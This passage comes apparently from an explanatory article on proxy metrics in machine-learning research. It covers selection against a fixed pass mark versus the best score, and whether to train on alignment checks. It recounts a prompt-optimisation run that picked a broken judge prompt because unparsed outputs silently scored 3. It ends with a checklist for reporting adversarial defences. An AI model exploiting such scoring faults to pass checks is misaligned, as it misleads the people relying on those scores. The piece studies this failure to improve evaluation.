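The argument holds for a fixed pass mark but not for choosing the highest score. In the nonsense example, a developer who accepts any answer in the top half of scores gets nonsense once in 5,000 accepted answers, however many candidates they try, but one who takes the best of 50,000 almost always gets nonsense. Ordinary model development falls between the two, since researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

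Withholding every check from training would also be a mistake. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, and argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others when held back for testing. A reasonable division is to train on checks that are hard to satisfy by accident and keep at least one independent check for the end.

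Selection can also exploit a fault in the scoring code. Wahi had one language model rewrite the instructions for a second model, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. He kept the instructions that brought the judge's ratings closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring program could not read, so the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the broken version was selected. Reading a few of the judge's outputs would have exposed the fault, but new test cases might not have, because a constant 3 could score well on those too.

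### What a paper should report

Carlini and colleagues list what a paper on a new defence should disclose, and much of their list applies to other surrogates. Together with the failures described above, it suggests a minimum:

- The intended goal in words, the formula that replaces it, and at least one case that would satisfy the formula but not the goal.
- What happens to the goal when the surrogate reaches its optimum, or why the researchers could not test this.
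- The surrogate and a reference score throughout optimization, including some way past the chosen stopping point, with the number of steps or samples or the KL divergence at each measurement.
- The evaluator that measured the goal, whether it or a similar model took part in training or selection, and its error rates on human-labelled outputs of the optimized system.
- For a defence, what the attacker knows and may do, the strongest adaptive attack, and whether doubling the number of steps still raises its success rate.
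- How many versions the researchers tried and how they chose the one they report.

Researchers should also report how many examples fooled the network under at least one attack. If one attack fools a network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50 percent under each attack, but at least one attack fools it on every image.

Releasing the code and trained models helps others find mistakes. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them. Even a complete report can't replace thinking about the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and note that the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy all of them.
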